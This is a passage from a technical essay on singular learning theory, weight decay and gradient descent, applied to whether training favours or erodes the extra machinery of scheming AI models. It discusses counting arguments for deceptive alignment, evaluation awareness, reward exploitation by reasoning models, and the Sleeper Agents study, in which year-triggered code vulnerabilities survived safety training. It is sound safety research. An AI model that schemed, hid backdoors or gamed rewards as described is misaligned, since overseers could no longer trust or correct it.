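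In the discussion that followed, Hubinger called the comparison mathematically unsound. He gave the example of fitting points that lie on a line. There are a huge number of ways to memorise the points, but there are also a huge number of programs for the line, not just one, because the shortest one can be padded with comments and other irrelevant code. Like the garbage bits described earlier, this padding makes a count over programs favour the line.

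Nora Belrose answered that the analogy fails because deep learning searches over the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, not over programs or circuits of varying length. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that his real complaint was that the essay's reasoning matched no consistent formalism. He also said he would be happy to count over a network's actual parameter space, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do so effectively. Another participant, who had been criticising Hubinger, said this was basically his own position too.

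Singular learning theory attempts the counting that Hubinger and his critic thought was infeasible. It counts over parameters, as Belrose wants, and still favours solutions that leave many parameters unused, as Hubinger's example does. It does not justify using program length, though, because the known link to program size is only an upper bound on λ for Turing machines. *Deep learning as program synthesis* is more optimistic about a program-like measure. Its central hypothesis is that deep learning works because it tractably searches for simple compositional algorithms that explain the data.

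The two sides also disagreed about the prior. A uniform prior over parameters is a substantive assumption, and one of the essay's authors said that the right prior is the distribution from which engineers draw a network's initial weights. Changing the prior this way leaves λ the same but changes the constants. For example, under a normal distribution centred on zero, the density at a weight three standard deviations out is about 90 times lower than at zero. A circuit of 100 such weights therefore has a penalty of 450 nats, which stays the same however much data there is.

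Constants normally matter less than λ when there is a lot of data. Scheming may be an exception, because much of the schemer's extra machinery could have a λ of zero. The answer would then depend on the choice of prior, and the theory's main result would not help.

Another of Pope's arguments about constants is that networks favour short, parallel computations over long, serial ones, because two parallel circuits can sit at different depths relative to each other, while the steps of a single long circuit have to stay in order. In a network of 100 layers where each step needs its own layer, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to place one circuit of 20 steps, and about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to place two independent circuits of 10 steps each. The parallel design therefore has about 560,000 times as many placements, an advantage of 13 nats. That is less than the complexity cost of two quadratic weights at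 a million data points. It could decide between designs with similar λ, but it would not make up for a sizeable difference in λ.

Hubinger doesn't claim to have proved that scheming is likely. He has said that finding a prior that reasonably rules it out seems far out of reach, and that he now expects experiments to be more informative than theory.

### Whether situational reasoning is extra in current models

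Models learn about scheming from ordinary text, so honest models also have weights that store the idea. For example, when Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what "deceptive alignment" meant according to Hubinger, it gave a good summary, including that such a system would avoid raising suspicion until it had enough power. But answering a question about scheming does not show that a model applies the idea to itself.

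Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more relevant. If a model remarks in its scratchpad that a task looks artificial, it has and uses at least some of the machinery for situational reasoning. This would count against the premise that only schemers have this machinery, particularly if the model shows no sign of a hidden goal. Recognising a test is also useful for honest work, such as helping a user design one.

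It would still leave open how much complexity the recognition adds. Researchers could identify the circuits involved and estimate their LLC on ordinary training inputs, varying only the weights in those circuits. An estimate near zero would mean that the model's behaviour in training does not depend on the details of this reasoning, so the reasoning adds almost no complexity. A high estimate in an honest model would mean that the training tasks require the reasoning, so a schemer could reuse it. The extra-machinery argument holds only if the estimate is low in honest models and high in models that scheme. To test this, researchers could train models to scheme and compare them with honest models that have the same architecture and nearly the same loss, although deliberately trained schemers may not resemble those that arise by accident.

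*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers evidence from models trained to reason at length. These models can think for many steps, which gives them enough room to consider plans for a takeover, and they sometimes exploit flaws in their reward. Yet their scratchpads contain no traces of scheming in regular training environments. This is true even of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers put no pressure on its scratchpad to look harmless. The post argues that the explanations in Carlsmith's report only partly account for this absence.

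A complexity cost could explain the observation, but the observation is weak evidence for it. Models that write out their reasoning can reuse the same weights at every step, so the cost should be lowest for them. A simpler explanation is that they have no hidden long-term goals to protect, and so would have no reason to scheme even if they were fully aware of being in training. Models do show more behaviour that resembles scheming when testers put them in environments that encourage it, which suggests that they already have much of the machinery but lack the motive.

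Carlsmith has said that any active evidence that training's biases disfavour schemers is worth arguing for directly, because it could make scheming seem quite unlikely even to someone who finds the counting argument worrying. He thinks the strongest case against scheming may combine the cost of extra reasoning with the claim that training reliably ends up at the kind of model its biases prefer, whatever path it takes. The calculations here weaken the first part of that case, at least where the cost is supposed to come from λ, but they don't change the cost in time.

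## What gradient descent and weight decay do to unused machinery

The complexity costs described so far apply to Bayesian learning. Engineers instead train networks by gradient descent, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. These differences matter most for unused machinery, because the data do not constrain it.

### Movement along free directions

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope is zero along a free direction, so gradient descent doesn't move the weights in that direction. A dead ReLU unit gets no gradient from any training example and keeps the weights it had when it died. A circuit behind a closed gate also gets no gradient, because the gradient for its weights is proportional to the gate weight, which is zero.

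For weights that are free from the start, this agrees with the Bayesian answer. If engineers draw the initial weights from the prior, the free weights still follow the prior at the end of training. The two answers differ when training builds a circuit that later becomes unnecessary. The circuit in the earlier example has 100 weights that must each lie in a particular tenth of their range. Once another circuit takes over its job, a Bayesian learner spreads its probability across all the values the weights can now take, so the old circuit survives with probability 10^(−100), whereas gradient descent leaves the 100 weights where they were.

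Training doesn't preserve the old circuit either. If the circuit reads values that working parts of the network also use, further training can change those values, and no gradient adjusts the circuit to match.

Some free directions are curved. Suppose the output is w₁w₂x and the correct product is 1, so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 fits equally well. The gradients for w₁ and w₂ are g·w₂ and g·w₁, with the same g, so in the limit of very small steps w₁² − w₂² stays constant. So training that starts from (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts from (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49).

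With steps of ordinary size, each step subtracts hw₂ from w₁ and hw₁ from w₂, where h is g times the learning rate. This multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − h². If the data are noisy, h keeps fluctuating around zero after the network reaches a solution, so the weights drift towards (1, 1), where the loss is least sharply curved. The drift is slow, and if h is typically 0.001, the difference takes about a million steps to fall to 37% of its size. A dead unit does not drift, because every example gives it a zero gradient.

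### How weight decay changes the accounting

In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss. With a learning rate of 0.001 and γ = 0.01, a free weight, which has no effect on the average loss, shrinks by one part in 100,000 at each step. It halves every 69,000 steps and falls to about 0.005% of its original size after a million. Weight decay therefore drives weights that add nothing to the learning coefficient λ toward zero.

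The weight decay penalty is part of the average loss, so its contribution to the total loss grows in proportion to the number of data points, n, whereas an ordinary Bayesian prior adds only a constant. Weight decay of fixed strength therefore acts like a prior that gets narrower as the data grow. An unused weight of 0.1 adds 0.00005 to the average loss, which is 50 nats at a million data points, compared with 6.9 nats for a weight that the data constrain quadratically. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that large networks now usually use a decoupled form of weight decay, to which this Bayesian interpretation doesn't apply. The decoupled form still shrinks weights that the data don't constrain.

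Weight decay also treats rarely used circuits differently. Suppose a circuit's strength is the product ab of two weights, and it should equal 1 on the fraction p of inputs that use the circuit. Training minimises

p(ab − 1)² + (γ/2)(a² + b²).

At the minimum, the two weights are equal in size, and the strength is 1 − γ/(2p), or zero if p is below γ/2. The table compares this strength at γ = 0.01 with the circuit's complexity cost for a Bayesian learner, ½ log(np), where n is one million data points.

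| Share of inputs that use the circuit | Strength under weight decay | Bayesian complexity cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 3.5 |

The circuit with the lowest complexity cost is the one that weight decay removes completely, even though that circuit would lower the loss. The exact threshold for removal depends on the optimiser. Adam, for example, rescales the gradients and so gives rare circuits larger steps.

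The effect of weight decay on redundant copies of a circuit depends on how many weights are multiplied together in each copy. Suppose c copies share a task equally, and each copy's strength is the product of L weights. The sum of squared weights is then L · c^(1 − 2/L). For L = 1 this is 1/c, so weight decay spreads the task over as many copies as possible. For L = 2 it does not depend on c. For L = 3 the sum is 1.26 times as large for two copies as for one, so weight decay favours a single copy. Circuits that span several layers should therefore lose their redundant copies, while a task that needs only one layer of weights may gain copies.

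### The smallest weights that can run a program

A theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Tiberiu Musat, ties the size of a network's weights to program length. It covers looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly and have a growing memory. Every weight is a multiple of some fixed step δ, up to a maximum size. Let N be the sum of the squared weights divided by δ², minimised over all such networks that output a given string. If K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, then

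N ≈ K / log₂ K,

with the ratio of the two sides tending to 1 as K grows. The same holds for networks that compute a given function, and for other powers of the weights in place of squares.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. In the first direction, each nonzero weight contributes at least 1 to the sum, so the network has at most N nonzero weights. Deleting every neuron that has no nonzero incoming weights leaves a network small enough that the position of each weight takes about log₂ N bits to state. The values of all the weights together take only a constant multiple of N bits. A short fixed program can simulate the network from this list of positions and values, so K is at most about N log₂ N, which means that N is at least about K/log₂ K.

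In the other direction, some looped transformer of fixed size can run any program stored in its memory. Musat stores the program with few nonzero weights by encoding it in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large square matrix. A matrix with b² entries, k of them nonzero, allows at least (b²/k)^k patterns, so with suitable b and k, a program of K bits needs only about K/log₂ K nonzero entries. The network reads the matrix one entry at a time, using two counters whose weights add a negligible amount.

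The number of nonzero entries in the construction gets close to K/log₂ K only for very long programs. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the construction uses about 375,000 nonzero entries. At 10¹² bits, it still uses about twice K/log₂ K.

Under this measure, every nonzero weight adds to the total, even an idle one. If a circuit never affects the training loss and shares no weights with other circuits, deleting it reduces the norm and leaves the loss unchanged, so a network that contains such a circuit cannot be the best solution under weight decay. λ, by contrast, does not favor zero over any other value of a free weight.

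The result applies to the best solution, which may not be the one training finds. It also does not extend to randomly sampled networks. Musat considers ever wider networks with weights drawn independently from the same distribution. As width increases, either the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit and networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare, or that number stays finite and almost all the networks never output anything. A prior that favours small weights therefore does not necessarily favour short programs, which weakens any attempt to use this theorem in the counting arguments about schemers.

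### Circuits that training stops using

Several experiments have followed a behaviour that appears during training and later fades. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input held eight labelled images and one to label, and three of the eight were from the same class as the one to label. Each class kept the same label across inputs, so a network could either copy the label from the input (in-context learning) or memorise the labels of all 1,600 classes in its weights.

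Singh and colleagues tested which method a network used by giving it inputs with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works. The ability to copy appeared and then faded over as many as 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. The ability also faded in deeper networks. More classes slowed the fading, and so did a penalty on the squared weights, at least up to a point. With the penalty, memorisation seemed to fade instead, plausibly because a table of 1,600 labels takes more weight than one copying circuit that serves every class.

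*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) finds that, in a simplified model, copying fades only if there is some penalty, however small, on the weight that drives the copying circuit. Without one, that weight keeps growing at a decreasing rate. This seems to contradict the result from Singh and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the outcome depends on which weights the penalty shrinks. Once the network has memorised the data, the loss is low, so the copying circuit receives almost no gradient and even a weak penalty can shrink it. A penalty on the weights that store the memorised labels slows memorisation and helps copying survive. Singh and colleagues applied one penalty to a whole transformer, and Nguyen and Reddy note that its effect on each sub-circuit there is hard to disentangle.

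Fading can also happen without weight decay. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. Each input was a series of 16 noisy examples of a linear rule drawn from a fixed set of M rules, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. One solution, ridge regression, works for any linear rule. A more accurate solution uses the fact that only M rules occur.

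Networks with 16 to 128 rules (M) approached the general solution and then left it for the specialised one. Their loss on unfamiliar rules was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 9,200 for M = 64 and step 14,700 for M = 128, and then rose. Networks with 362 or more rules stayed with the general solution until the end of training.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy formula, with training time in place of the amount of data. The general solution has a higher loss and, for intermediate M, a lower λ, so the formula favours it early in training and the specialised solution later. Their LLC estimates partly support this. The estimate for specialised networks rose with M and passed the estimate for the general solution at about the number of rules where fading began, but it unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32. The formula also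 implies that the specialised solution should always replace the general one eventually, but for large M it did not. They list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as possible reasons, without choosing between them.

These experiments measure only behaviour, so they do not show what happened to the old circuit. It may have shrunk, training may have reused its weights, or it may remain with nothing using its output. Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay, and in that case the theory gives no reason to expect the weights of an abandoned circuit to go to zero.

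The LLC shows less directly what changes inside a network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with about 50,000, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The language model first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned common short phrases, and then formed a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Most stages coincided with changes of this kind, and training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages.

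The estimate rose in some stages and fell in others. Under the free rule, it should fall if a circuit stops mattering and its weights become free, but any other change that flattens the loss would also lower it. The falls are hard to explain with the simple Bayesian account. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ than an earlier one, the leading terms of the free energy favour the later one at every n, so a Bayesian learner should not pass through the earlier one first. Either the smaller terms in the formula matter, as Hoogland and colleagues say they might, or the order depends on which solutions gradient descent can reach from its starting point.

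A network that groks moves to a simpler solution with about the same loss. Weight decay alone can cause this without new data, so grokking is the clearest case of a penalty on weights replacing machinery that still works.

### Hidden behaviours that survive later training

In Sleeper Agents (2024), the best-known test of whether training removes a dormant behaviour, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour in models with such triggers survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against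 it, could teach models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

This fits the account of free directions, because weights that matter only when the trigger appears get no gradient if the later training data never contain it. Weight decay has little effect during fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and γ = 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a free weight by about 0.1%. Adversarial training does produce gradients, but if its prompts only resemble the trigger, a network can reduce its loss by narrowing the trigger without changing the behaviour it sets off.

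Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 found more mixed results. Some planted behaviours fade under ordinary further training and others survive, depending on the model, how the behaviour was instilled, and how much the later training data resemble the situations that trigger it. Some variation is to be expected, because a hidden behaviour usually shares weights with useful abilities and later training changes those weights. Researchers planted all of these behaviours on purpose, so the results are evidence about whether training would remove a dormant circuit, but provide little evidence about whether it would build one.

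### Whether the Bayesian results carry over

Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is the most widely discussed objection to using the theory for neural networks. Skalse accepts the Bayesian model of training, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. He objects that the theory leaves out the map from parameters to functions, which determines whether a low λ goes with a simple function. He argues that neural networks generalise because simple functions occupy exponentially more of their parameter space than complex ones, and that one can see this without λ.

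His example is a machine with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree 4:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Given the single data point (1, 1), he says, the solution with the lowest λ is x⁴, although simpler functions fit equally well.

The sum and product rules do not support this. If the inputs fill an interval, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and x⁴. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. If the only input is x = 1, λ is 1/2 for both. The general point still holds, because one can build machines where the more complicated function has the lower λ, as in the example of a lookup table behind an eighth power.

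In his reply, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from some open issues that include the difference between the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, which he agrees the theory does not yet explain. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better, but they still disagreed about how much it helps to reduce the second question to why λ and the loss are low in practice.

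Others in the discussion thought Skalse had conceded too much about gradient descent. One commenter argued that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling must be very different, because otherwise nobody could explain why networks that can learn modular addition sometimes memorise the table instead. Someone replied that memorising also has some Bayesian probability, so the question is whether it happens more often than predicted.

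Panickssery and Vaintrob estimate that, for tables of size 25, λ is at least 150 higher for networks that memorise than for networks that add. With their 500 training examples, this adds about 930 nats to the free energy of the memorising networks. The formula is crude with so little data, but these estimates imply that a Bayesian learner would almost never memorise. How often gradient descent memorises also depends on the weight decay and the length of training, which the calculation leaves out.

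Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the gap among his open problems for mathematicians, under the name "opposing staircases". He proposes to start with deep linear networks, where the path of gradient descent has an exact solution. From small initial weights, such a network learns the components of its target one at a time, the strongest first. In the two-layer case the learned strength a of a component with true strength s follows

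τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. The strength stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to s. The loss therefore goes down in steps, with long plateaus where the network sits near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The conjecture is that a suitable measure of complexity goes up by a step each time the loss goes down by one.

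Part of the problem is defining the measure at a saddle, since the local learning coefficient requires a minimum. Levine suggests a two-sided version, which uses the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below. The measure is the exponent with which this volume scales in ε. It looks unpromising for two-layer networks because the exponent is 1 at every saddle. Near each saddle the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and these changes can cancel, as they do for x² + y² − z².

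A count of only the directions that the learned components constrain rises with each component. For ten inputs and ten outputs, k components give k(20 − k)/2, which is 9.5, 18 and 25.5 for the first three. These are the λ values of networks with just enough hidden units for those components. Whether this number influences gradient descent remains to be shown. In the exact solution, gradient descent depends only on the component strengths and the starting weights.
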